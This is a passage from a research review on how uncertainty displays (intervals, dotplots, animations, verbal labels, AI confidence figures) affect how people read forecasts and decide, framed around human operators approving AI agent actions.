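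Later research is not much more encouraging. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians. About a dozen of the studies dealt with confidence intervals. One common mistake was to think that if an experiment were repeated, the new average would fall inside the old 95% interval 95% of the time. The real figure is about 83%, because the new average varies too. Intervals did make people less likely to mistake a non-significant result for "no effect". In Australian research with university students, 39% made this mistake when they saw only a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw an interval.

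### The average and the next outcome

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in an average, and a prediction interval shows the range where the next single outcome is likely to fall. With enough data, the confidence interval can be very narrow while the prediction interval stays wide. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested how the choice between them affects readers. They told 2,351 online volunteers about a game in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins. An ordinary boulder slides 100 metres on average and a special one slides 104, but single slides vary so much that the special boulder wins only 57% of the time.

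Some volunteers saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals, which reached about one metre either side of each average, and others saw one with 95% prediction intervals, which reached about 30 metres. Both charts were correct, but when the caption matched the chart, people who saw confidence intervals put the special boulder's chance of winning at 86% on average, compared with 67% for people who saw prediction intervals. Giving both intervals in the caption narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the volunteers for failing a check question, but the results were similar with those people included.

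The scale was part of the problem, because the confidence-interval chart ran from 99 to 105 metres and a difference of four metres filled most of it. In a second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, redrawing the same intervals on a scale from 70 to 130 metres helped somewhat, but prediction intervals still worked better. When the true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, the average estimate rose by 3 percentage points among people who saw confidence intervals, compared with 10 among those who saw prediction intervals. Many in the confidence-interval group had already answered close to 100%, which left little room for an increase.

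An operator usually needs the prediction interval, because they are deciding about one action. In the earlier example, nine in ten database slowdowns after a clean-up last between 2 and 40 minutes. After 200 clean-ups, the company might know that the average slowdown is between 12 and 15 minutes. If the screen labelled that narrower range "expected slowdown", an operator could start a clean-up 20 minutes before a busy period and think the slowdown would end in time.

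### Common misreadings of a band

Even when a display shows the right interval, people can take its edge for a hard boundary and treat everything beyond it as impossible. They may also treat everything inside as equally likely, because the shading is uniform. In fact, if a forecast follows a bell curve, about 59% of outcomes fall in the middle half of a 90% band, 31% fall in its outer quarters and 10% fall outside. In *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, Kalinowski and colleagues investigated how 101 students thought likelihood was spread inside and outside an interval. Lytsy and colleagues report that the students held several competing misconceptions, so a single correction in the caption would probably not help all of them. The public makes a similar mistake with the cone on hurricane maps.

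Some readers also mistake uncertainty bands for forecasts of a daily high and low, an error the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc describe in research on weather forecasts. For example, a forecaster who is unsure about tomorrow's low might give a range of 1 to 9 degrees. A reader used to seeing a daily high and low takes 1 degree as the low and 9 as the high, and has no reason to suspect a mistake. Joslyn's group found that people made this error less often when they read the range as text without a picture.

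Biology students make a similar mistake with error bars. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* (2026), one student thought the bars showed the highest and lowest values in the data. The researchers found no sign of doubt in 77% of the written answers about error bars. Asking operators whether they understand a band is therefore a poor test of whether they do. Asking how often the outcome should fall outside the band is a better one.

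When a bar chart shows an average, people also judge values inside the bar to be more likely than values equally far from the average but above the bar. A bar for an average of 50 extends from 0 to 50, and viewers treat it as a container. They therefore judge 45, which is inside the bar, to be more likely than 55, which is outside, although the uncertainty is the same in both directions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that error bars do little to correct this bias.

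The same review describes how Correll and Gleicher compared bars with gradient plots, which fade towards less likely values, and violin plots, which narrow towards them. In one experiment, 96 online volunteers saw a poll result, a weather forecast or a financial forecast, with a red dot marking a possible outcome. The bias appeared with bars but not with the symmetrical charts. People also had to say whether the real result would be above or below the dot. They followed the plotted average in 83% of trials with bars and in about 89% with gradient and violin plots, a modest gain from a design change that takes almost no effort.

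Kerns and Wilmer asked hundreds of people to draw dots on bar graphs of averages to show where they thought the underlying data lay. According to Medical Xpress (2022), about one in five got the graph categorically wrong. A common error is to read the top of the bar as the upper limit of the data. *The Paradox of Certainty* compared several chart types and found that bar graphs produced the least accurate estimates of the average, because many people placed it halfway up the bar. An operator who made this mistake with a projected risk would read a bar ending at 8% as a typical risk of 4%.

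### Charts that people can count

Several formats replace the smooth band with separate outcomes. The simplest, a natural frequency, gives a count such as "8 in 100" instead of a percentage. An icon array draws that count as a grid of small pictures, for example 100 patients with 8 in a different colour.

*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) summarises earlier evidence for presenting probabilities as counts and as icon arrays. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people were more likely to reason correctly with Bayes' rule when word problems used counts. In another study, counts helped more medical experts correctly estimate the precision of a test. A review by Garcia-Retamero and Cokely found that icon arrays improved people's estimates of health risks. Counts should help with alarms too, because "90 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms" makes a monitor's low precision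 obvious without any calculation.

For the customer database, an icon array could show 100 clean-ups with 8 of them marked. It would have to be labelled "100 clean-ups like this one" so that operators don't mistake the icons for customer records.

A quantile dotplot shows the forecast for a quantity such as time as a set of dots that can be counted. To draw one with 20 dots, a program divides the forecast into 20 equally likely slices, puts a dot at the middle of each slice, and stacks dots that fall close together. Each dot stands for a 5% chance. If two dots lie beyond 30 minutes, the chance of a slowdown longer than that is about 10%. If the program placed the dots by random draws instead, the picture would change each time it was drawn.

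Kay and colleagues tested dotplots on 541 people, 90% of whom already used a bus-arrival app. Each person saw four kinds of chart with realistic predictions for buses in Seattle and estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would arrive within ten minutes. People slightly overestimated the chances with all four charts. Their estimates varied least with the 20-dot chart. For a true chance of 50%, the standard deviation of those estimates was about 11 percentage points, and the chart was about 1.15 times as precise as a density plot, which draws the forecast as a smooth curve. A dotplot with 100 dots did no better than the density plot, perhaps because people judged the area instead of counting dots.

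The gain is real but small compared with the remaining scatter. With the 20-dot chart, but not the others, people were somewhat more accurate when they felt more confident. Early designs put the single best-guess time at the edge of the screen, and the designers concluded that this let people pay too little attention to the uncertainty. They moved the best guess onto the distribution so that anyone looking at one would see the other.

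A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation that shows possible outcomes drawn from a forecast, one at a time. Viewers can judge how likely an event is from how often it appears. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) assigned online volunteers to one of the three formats and measured how far their answers were from the truth. For most questions about a single quantity, the formats led to about equally accurate answers. When people had to compare two or three quantities, the animation led to much more accurate answers.

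Animation's advantage with several quantities may come from showing them all under the same conditions in each frame. Suppose two possible clean-up plans both run slowly when the network is busy. Separate error bars show each plan's range but not that the plans slow down together. An animation shows both plans together in each frame, so the viewer can count how often one is faster than the other.

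*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) used a more realistic task. Online volunteers looked at a year of simulated job figures and decided whether they came from a growing or a flat job market, using reference charts that showed both trends with their uncertainty. In the first experiment, 50 people did the task with both animated bars and error bars. With the animation, they needed 0.68 units less evidence to choose correctly, on a scale where 9 units made the answer very easy. A second experiment compared animated lines with a static chart that showed 50 lines at once. People needed 1.22 units less evidence with the animation at 400 milliseconds per frame, but at 100 milliseconds the advantage was smaller and could have been chance. Most people did about equally well with either format. The average difference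 came mainly from a minority, mostly in the static group, who could barely do the task.

Each format also has a limit on how small a risk it can show. This matters for agents because an operator's decision threshold may be only 2%.

| Format | An outcome with an 8% chance | An outcome with a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot with 20 dots | Two dots | No dots |
| Quantile dotplot with 100 dots | Eight dots | Two dots |
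| Icon array with 100 icons | Eight icons | Two icons |
| Hypothetical outcome plot, 400 milliseconds per frame | One frame every 5 seconds on average | One frame every 20 seconds on average |

The 20-dot chart that did best in the bus experiment would therefore leave out a 2% risk, which is large enough to justify stopping the action. A 100-dot chart would show it as two dots at the far edge, which are easy to count even if the dots in the crowded middle are not. An operator who watched the animation for ten seconds would have about a 60% chance of never seeing the 2% outcome. For rare harms, an icon array or a plain count seems the safer choice, although none of these experiments compared the formats on risks that small.

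### Words for probability

Some displays use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives each such word a fixed range in its reports. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "very likely" above 90%. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people read these words in IPCC reports, with samples from 24 countries. People's interpretations were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" events to be likelier than the definition allows and "very likely" events to be less likely. Their interpretations moved closer to the definitions when the sentences gave the numerical range next to the word.

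Even an operator who had memorized the definitions would lose information, because "very unlikely" covers both 1.5% and 8%, which are on opposite sides of a 2% decision threshold. Verbal labels are more useful alongside numbers than in place of them.

### When the question creates the result

The results of all these experiments depend on how the researchers asked people what they understood. Hullman (2016), in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, argues that the way researchers ask can make charts appear to differ when they do not. Most people do not have a probability in mind until someone asks for one, and their answer depends on the form of the question. On a rating scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", for example, people tend to use all the categories about equally often, so a set of charts that all show low risks could still get ratings across the whole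 scale. People asked for a range that they are 90% sure of tend to make it too narrow.

People can also give correct answers without understanding the chart. Someone asked whether the difference between two averages is reliable may ignore the error bars and look only at the size of the gap. If large gaps in the experiment happen to be reliable and small ones unreliable, this person will still answer correctly. Hullman recommends including cases where the shortcut fails, asking people how they reached their answers, and adding a group that is shown no uncertainty. She also suggests asking for counts, such as "how many times out of 100", or having people build a whole distribution from markers.

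Later studies adopted some of this advice. In their second experiment, Hofman and colleagues asked for the chance of winning, then had people place 100 balls in 20 bins to show where 100 slides of each boulder would end. People who had seen confidence intervals got the averages about right but put the balls too close together. Because the misreading appeared with two quite different kinds of question, the wording probably did not cause it. Kale and colleagues measured performance by inferring people's sensitivity from repeated choices between two trends, rather than by asking for probabilities.

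The choice of questions can affect how well people appear to understand confidence intervals. Hoekstra and colleagues gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six statements about an interval, all false by the strict definition, and only about 2% rejected all six. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, object that the lack of any true statements may have produced this result. They also argue that some of the statements have a correct reading. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, had answered a similar objection from other critics by pointing out that nothing in the data suggested people had the correct reading in mind.

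The most disputed statement is that there is a 95% probability that the true average lies in this particular confidence interval. Under the strict definition, the 95% describes the method over many repetitions, not any single interval. For a risk display, this statement may be the least important, because an operator who ignores the distinction will often make the same decision as one who respects it. Confusing the average with the next outcome, as the boulder players did, is far more likely to change what an operator does.

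Hullman co-wrote all the studies of dotplots and outcome plots described here, so tests by unconnected groups would be valuable. A critic at Perceptual Edge, a blog on data visualization, dismissed the 2015 study of outcome plots as naive about how people use charts in the real world. The criticism is fair for busy operators, who may not stop to watch an animation, but it does not undermine the finding that people who do watch can judge several quantities more accurately.

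### Numeracy, training and practice

Research by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic on health risks found that visual aids helped most when people had low numeracy (skill with numbers) but reasonably good graph literacy (skill in reading charts). People who are good with numbers need visual aids less, and people who cannot read graphs get little from them.

Statistical training helps less than one might expect. In Hoekstra's survey, experience and performance were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Lytsy and colleagues report a study in which 80% of methodology instructors made at least one mistake on six statements about a significance test, compared with about 90% of research psychologists and all of the psychology students. In American studies of medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing teachers, the share of correct answers to questions about confidence intervals ranged from about 12%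 to 46%. These tests covered definitions, though, and someone who can't define an interval may still use a familiar forecast sensibly.

None of the experiments described here tested people who supervise automated systems for a living. Unlike online volunteers, these operators see the same display again and again, which should help them. Kay and colleagues argue that regular users can learn to correct for a consistent bias, but not for estimates that vary at random. In the first experiment by Kale and colleagues, people's judgments became more consistent in the second half, although nobody told them which answers were right.

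Learning to correct a bias takes feedback, however. Bus passengers soon find out when the bus arrives, but an operator who approves clean-ups with a 2% risk would see one failure in fifty on average, perhaps months later, and would get no feedback on the clean-ups they refused.

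## Experiments on deciding with uncertain projections

An operator who has read a chart correctly still has to choose what to do. In experiments on that choice, people see a forecast, decide whether to act, and earn or lose money depending on the outcome. Because the researchers set the payoffs, they can work out the best choice for each forecast and compare it with what people do. The charts people read most accurately often don't lead to the best decisions.

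### A decision to cut the power

In dry, windy weather, electricity companies in places such as California sometimes switch off part of the grid so that a tree blown into a power line cannot start a wildfire. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three experiments on this decision, with 923 online volunteers in total and with plans and hypotheses registered in advance. Each volunteer played a grid operator, who saw a chart of the past hour's wind speed and a forecast for the next hour with a 50% band, then chose whether to leave a circuit on or turn it off. Wind above 50 miles per hour was dangerous.

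A correct choice earned 5 cents. Turning the circuit off always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind crossed the limit cost 10 cents.

| Choice | Wind stays below the limit | Wind crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the circuit on | Gain 5 cents | Lose 10 cents |
| Turn it off | Lose 2 cents | Gain 3 cents |

If the chance of crossing is p, leaving the circuit on earns 5 − 15p cents on average and turning it off earns 5p − 2 cents. Turning it off is better when p is above 35%, which is the decision threshold. In the first experiment, the charts showed chances of 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. An ideal operator would therefore leave the circuit on at 25% or below and turn it off at 50% or above.

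Some charts in that experiment had a caption saying that the forecasters had high or low confidence. At a 25% chance of crossing, the low-confidence caption multiplied the odds of a shut-off by about 1.8, compared with the same chart without a caption. This raises the probability of a shut-off by at most 15 percentage points, for example from 42% to 57%. The same caption reduced the odds of a shut-off by about 26% at a 50% chance of crossing and by about 42% at a 75% chance. The high-confidence caption made little difference except at a 95% chance, where it led to more shut-offs.

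So doubts about the forecast made people more cautious just below the threshold and less cautious above it, and both changes cost them money. The outcomes followed the percentages on the charts, so the caption should not have changed any decision. In real life, low confidence can be a good reason to look for more information, but the volunteers could only choose on or off, and they needed only the probability to make that choice.

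Fygenson and colleagues recommend showing low confidence when a designer wants to temper readers' decisions. That would help if the forecasters' percentages were too extreme. But forecasters who know this could correct the percentages themselves, which seems safer than leaving each operator to guess how much to adjust them.

### When the band touches the line

The 50% band was chosen based on earlier work with the same task. *Decisions in the Balance* (Laura Matzen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of drawing the same wind forecasts and five ways of wording them. People's choices depended mostly on how wide the drawing was and whether any part of it crossed the limit, even when they could pick which drawings to see or combine several. Fygenson and colleagues report that earlier participants in this task also cut the power more often when they saw a 95% band than when they saw a 50% band.

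People who act when the uncertainty band touches the limit are implicitly using a threshold for the probability of crossing it. A 50% band normally leaves a quarter of the outcomes above it and a quarter below, so its upper edge reaches the limit when the chance of crossing is 25%. A wider band reaches the limit when that chance is lower.

| Uncertainty band | Chance of crossing when the upper edge reaches the limit |
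|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 2.5% |
| 96% | 2% |

In the wind experiments, someone who turned the circuit off whenever the 50% band went above the line would have made the best choice at every level tested. With a 95% band, the same person would also turn it off at a 5% chance of crossing, which loses 6 cents on average compared with leaving it on.

The same thing could happen with the company's database. Suppose the 90% band for the slowdown after a clean-up runs from 2 to 40 minutes, and the busy period starts in 38 minutes. The band overlaps the busy period, but the chance that the slowdown lasts that long is only a little over 5%. If an overrun would cost ten times as much as postponing the clean-up, postponing is worthwhile only when the chance of an overrun is above 10%. The operator should therefore go ahead, but someone who acts on the overlap would postpone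 the clean-up.

A designer could use this habit by choosing the band whose edge matches the operator's threshold, which would be a 96% band for a threshold of 2%. This only works if everyone who uses the screen has the same threshold and it doesn't change. Otherwise, it would be better to state the chance of crossing the limit.

### Colours, blur and a forecaster's doubts

In their second and third experiments, Fygenson and colleagues tested whether colour, transparency and blur could replace the caption about confidence. They applied these either to small symbols below the chart or to the band itself. Most of these designs affected decisions about as much as the caption did.

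Transparent symbols and a blurred edge around the band were exceptions. With each, the difference between low and high confidence was larger below the threshold than above it. Blur is hard to use on a band because it makes the band look wider, which changes the forecast people see. The researchers instead drew a grey "fog" around the band and made it darker for lower confidence. The volunteers rated the fog a less natural sign of uncertainty than blurred symbols, but a more natural sign of danger. The dark outline may have made the forecast look more threatening.

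The volunteers also rated red, yellow and green marks as a very natural way to show danger, far more natural than the other kinds of symbol. They rated these colours highly for uncertainty too, so people do not read them only as danger. But an operator could easily take a red mark meaning "we have little data on this" to mean "this will probably go wrong". The volunteers gave these ratings after using the marks with a legend, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just learned.

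*Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) tested maps that used transparency to show risk. Fewer people chose to evacuate with these maps than with other ways of showing the same information. Adding clear borders removed only part of the difference.

In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) asked 90 people to imagine working for the Red Cross and deciding whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night from a virtual budget, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000, so sending them was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above about 17%. Each forecast was a quantile dotplot of the night's lowest temperature. People took more risk than was best when the forecast had no confidence label, and were too cautious when a label indicated that the forecasters had low confidence in it.

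The effect of the low-confidence label varied widely between people. It changed the temperature at which they stopped sending blankets by less than 1°F for 46 of the 90, and by more than 2°F for 17. In a second experiment with 90 people, which also varied the spread of the forecasts, the label had a smaller effect. Depending on the spread, between 32% and 41% of people took more risk with the label than without it.

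These results may not conflict with those from the wind task. Padilla and colleagues analysed each person's switching point, which a label could move up or down. Their analysis could not separately detect whether a label made people less decisive on both sides of that point, as in the wind experiments. The forecasts without labels always came first, so practice could explain some of the change when the labels appeared. The high-, medium- and low-confidence forecasts came in random order, so practice cannot explain the differences between them.

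When Padilla and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the forecasts, the ratings varied with the labels and hardly changed with the spread of the dots. The spread mattered more in people's decisions. Asking operators how much they trust a projection is therefore a poor way to find out which parts of it influence them.

### Estimating well and deciding well

In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020), 622 online volunteers managed a fantasy sports team. A chart showed them the range of scores the team might get with and without a new player. They estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then used the same chart to decide whether to spend $1 million of virtual money on the player for a chance to win $3.17 million. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, so buying the player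 was worthwhile only if it raised that chance above about 82%.

The experiment tested four kinds of chart, each with and without a line marking the average. People underestimated the player's effect with all eight designs. Without the line, their estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with smooth density curves, 14.0 with animated outcomes and 14.8 with 95% intervals.

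The designs ranked differently for decisions, and the ranking depended on how wide the forecasts were relative to the axis. When the forecasts were narrow, decisions were least biased with density curves without the average or dotplots with it. When the forecasts were wide, people bought the player too readily with every design. Without the average line, they were as likely to buy as not when the chance of winning was still 9.5 points too low to justify the price. Decisions were then least biased with density curves and intervals without the average, although intervals had led to the worst estimates. Dotplots with the average made people the most sensitive to differences between players, but the gap between the best and worst designs was only about one point.

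Adding the average changed estimates by around one percentage point, in either direction. In most cases it made decisions slightly worse, shifting the chance of winning at which people were willing to buy by about two percentage points. The exception was dotplots of narrow forecasts, where it removed a bias towards buying.

The width of the forecasts mattered far more. People's buying point was close to the best one when forecasts were narrow and almost ten points off when they were wide. Of the 442 people who gave a usable description of their strategy, 62% mentioned only how far apart the two forecasts were, not how much each could vary. On a fixed axis, an equally valuable player looks further from the rest of the team when scores vary widely. The scale of the axis on an operator's screen is therefore a bigger concern than whether to mark the average.

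### Separating a poor display from a poor use of it

People can decide badly because the display leaves something out or because they do not use what it shows. The benchmark from Wu and colleagues measures both problems. The first step is to calculate how much a perfect decision maker would earn knowing only how often each outcome occurs, and how much they would earn if they also had the display. The difference is the most that the display could add to their earnings.

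In the car park example, salting needlessly brings a loss of 10 and leaving ice unsalted brings a loss of 100. There are four equally common forecasts, with chances of frost of about 0.6%, 5%, 11% and 16%. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which gives an average loss of 7.96 a day. Salting only on days with the two riskier forecasts is the best policy with a forecast, and it lowers the average loss to 5.69. If a chart leaves out the spread of temperatures, even a perfect reader can do no better than 7.96. Wu and colleagues call this "information loss", and training cannot make up for it.

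The second step uses people's answers. Suppose harm followed in 10% of the cases where operators estimated the risk at 1%. The researchers replace the operators' choices in those cases with the best choice for a 10% risk. Any improvement is the optimization loss, because the answers contained information that people had not used to make good decisions. The remaining gap between these corrected choices and a perfect reader's choices is the belief loss.

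The distinction matters for the 1,000 agent actions in the earlier calculation, of which 900 have a 0.5% risk and 100 have a 10% risk. In each case below, the operators approve all of them, and the expected cost is 145,000 instead of 65,000.

| What the screen shows | What operators believe | Kind of loss | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45% for every action | 1.45% for every action | Information loss | Show the risk of each action |
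| 0.5% or 10% | 1% for every action | Belief loss | Make the difference easier to see |
| 0.5% or 10% | 0.5% or 1% | Optimization loss | Train operators on what the numbers mean, or mark the threshold |

Counting losses could not distinguish these cases. Recording which actions the operators approved could not either, because several beliefs lead to the same decision. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest also asking people for their estimates.

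Wu and colleagues applied the method to the fantasy sports experiment. Without correction, people's estimates would have led to fairly poor decisions. After correction, the same estimates would have led to much better ones, so people had learned a good deal from the charts but had trouble expressing it as a number. Their actual decisions were almost as good as that information allowed. Kale and colleagues had suggested that people may judge the same chart differently for different purposes. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the question asked how often one score beats another, which is harder to read from the charts than the chance of winning and less relevant to the decision.

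### When 97% of the best result is less than it seems

In a 2018 experiment reported in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues asked online volunteers when they would leave to catch a bus. They gained points for time at their destination and for time spent on other things before leaving, and lost points for waiting at the stop. After each choice, they saw when the bus had come.

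With a 50-dot chart, people's choices were worth 97% of the best possible result on average, 5 percentage points more than with a single best-guess arrival time for the bus. People did nearly as well with cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus has come by each minute. Choices with the best displays improved by about 5 points during the experiment, so practice with feedback mattered about as much as the display.

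Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time could earn 92%, 90% and 96% of the best result in the three versions of the task. A score of 97% is therefore only a little more than halfway from ignoring the display to using it perfectly. The volunteers also had little reason to study the charts, because using them perfectly would have added less than 30 cents to their pay.

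The wind experiments gave participants a stronger financial incentive to read the charts. In the first experiment, participants received a fixed payment of $2.80 plus a bonus based on their decisions over 36 forecasts. The expected bonus was about 3 cents for someone who ignored the charts and always turned the circuit off, and about 93 cents for someone who read them perfectly.

The ranking of the bus displays is also less certain than it first seemed. Fernandes and colleagues ranked them by people's final choices. When Wu and colleagues analysed all the choices with a different statistical model, short text statements of probability came first in all three versions of the task, and the 50-dot chart came fourth, fourth and eighth. Wu's team could not reproduce the original figures exactly, so their ranking isn't final either. They also found that most displays helped people tell one forecast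 from another, and that much of the remaining loss came from poor choices.

The benchmark can make a display look more complete than it is. Each forecast in the bus experiment had a different average arrival time, so a perfect reader who knew the full set of forecasts could work out the spread from the average alone. The chart that showed only a best guess therefore counted as complete. A real passenger could not have worked out the spread this way, and neither could an operator who sees a new kind of action.

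### When more caution is a mistake

Dotplots and animations did badly in an experiment on retirement savings. In *Effect of uncertainty visualizations on myopic loss aversion and equity premium puzzle* (2021), Wesslen, Karduni and colleagues asked 198 online volunteers who owned investments to divide their savings between two unnamed funds, one holding stocks and the other government bonds. People who saw the possible returns as intervals or bar charts put more into stocks than people who saw dots, density curves or animations.

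The researchers counted this as better because putting everything into stocks gave the highest average return over 30 years. They estimated that a hypothetical investor starting with $50,000 would end up with over $600,000 using the best displays and around $450,000 using density curves. But each display was tested on only about 25 people, and preferring a smaller but safer pension is not a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that some charts make people more cautious than it is that those charts are worse. Extra caution helps if an operator approves too many risky actions, but does harm if they already refuse too many safe ones.

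People also put much less into stocks when the charts showed possible returns for one year than when they showed average yearly returns over 30 years, although the money would stay invested for 30 years in both cases. Designers of a risk display for an AI agent face a similar choice between showing the risk of a single action and the risk over many actions. A 0.1% risk of data loss looks negligible for a single action, but over 1,000 independent actions the chance of at least one loss is 63%.

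### Several forecasts or one combined forecast

An operator may have projections from more than one source, such as two monitoring models that give different results for the same deletion. The screen can show them separately or combined. Earlier research cited by Fygenson and colleagues found that people trust a chart of one combined forecast more than a chart of several. The combined chart is simpler, but it can make the future look more certain than it is. With separate forecasts, people can see how the forecasts differ, but they have to work out the most likely outcome themselves.

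When people combine several estimates in their heads, they tend to average them, according to research that Padilla and colleagues review. They do this better when each estimate is shown as a dotplot or density curve than as an interval or single number.

Averaging can hide disagreement between models that the operator needs to know about. Suppose one model estimates the risk of a deletion at 1% and another at 15%, and the operator has no reason to believe one more than the other. The average is 8%, the same as if both models had estimated 8%. With a threshold of 2%, the operator should refuse in either case if they have to decide at once. But if they can find out which model is right, knowing about the disagreement is useful, because they could approve the deletion if the true risk was 1%. With the earlier costs of 200 for stopping and 10,000 for a loss, a check would be worth up to 50.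 If both models had correctly estimated 8%, it would be worth nothing. A display can keep the benefits of averaging and still show the disagreement by giving the combined figure first and the separate ones beside it.

### Volunteers and trained operators

Most of this evidence comes from online volunteers playing for small bonuses. *Decisions in the Balance* is the main exception, because its fourth experiment tested professional grid operators with experience of real shut-offs. They were more cautious than the volunteers overall, but the width of the drawing and whether it touched the line also influenced them.

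Their caution may have been reasonable. In the game, the penalty for wrongly leaving the circuit on was only a few times the penalty for an unnecessary shut-off, while a real wildfire can destroy a town. The professionals may have applied the much lower threshold for cutting the power that they use at work. How often volunteers cut the power is therefore a poor guide to how often operators would, but a display that makes volunteers more cautious may well make operators more cautious too. Fygenson and colleagues likewise ask readers to interpret their results as differences between displays.

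So far, this evidence comes from one occupation and one kind of decision. Researchers have tested the captions and coloured marks for forecasters' confidence only with non-experts. A professional who knows the forecasters may give their doubts either more or less weight than a non-expert would.

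## Experiments on showing an AI system's own confidence

Many AI systems can attach a confidence figure, such as "87% sure", to an answer. An operator could use this figure to decide which answers to accept and which to check, provided it is usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Some confidence figures come from the probabilities that a model gives to the words it produces. Others come from asking the model how sure it is, and its reply can depend on the form of the question. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked AI models about their confidence in 1,260 answers, once as a percentage and once as a category. In 331 cases, the models answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a category. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that a model's stated confidence shows whether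 its answer is correct.

People are also unsure what a confidence figure means. In interviews about chatbots reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high", but several switched between conflicting interpretations of AI confidence within a single conversation.

### More selective trust, but no better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online volunteers guessed whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, they made their own guess and could then switch to an AI model's answer. Half of them also saw the model's well-calibrated confidence, shown as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people.

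Volunteers who saw the confidence figure switched to the model's answer more often when the figure was above 80%. Those who did not see it switched at about the same rate regardless of the model's confidence. Showing the figure therefore made people's trust more selective, but it did not significantly improve their final answers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the model's mistakes and people's. When the model's confidence was high, most volunteers already agreed with it, so they had few answers to change. When its confidence was low, the case was usually hard for people too. The volunteers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence, so the volunteers gained nothing by rejecting its doubtful answers. An operator who can check customer records for unpaid invoices is in a better position, because they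 can use a low confidence figure to decide where to look.

### Learning to correct a biased figure

People who use the same system repeatedly may learn how reliable its confidence figures are. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 online volunteers. In each of 50 rounds, the volunteers watched moving dots for a second, then saw a simulated AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI's answer was scored as right half the time.

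Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of confidence.

| Kind of confidence | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard confidence figure. The group with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

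Many people shown the reversed scale did not learn it. In that group, 44% were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. A statistical model of their choices suggests that these people ended up ignoring the confidence figure, because they had stopped believing that high confidence meant a right answer but hadn't worked out that it meant a wrong one.

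The task made learning easy. Li and Steyvers note that people got immediate feedback and could not check the AI's answer themselves. Operators who approve deletions rarely get feedback that quickly.

The confidence figures were also far more informative than those of real agents. Someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, even though the AI's answers were no better than chance. The GPT reviewer's figures in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues barely separated working solutions from failed ones, so an operator would learn little from them.

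### When doubt appears in the wrong places

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calculates that a person can do better with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings in which a person told an AI model which puzzle pieces to place, without seeing the board. The model placed the right piece only about 36% of the time. The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in five groups, each of which saw a different version. Participants judged each move and said whether they would accept it.

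| What people saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

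With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a description of the piece helped considerably, although it contained no confidence figure. People could compare the description with the instruction and notice a mismatch.

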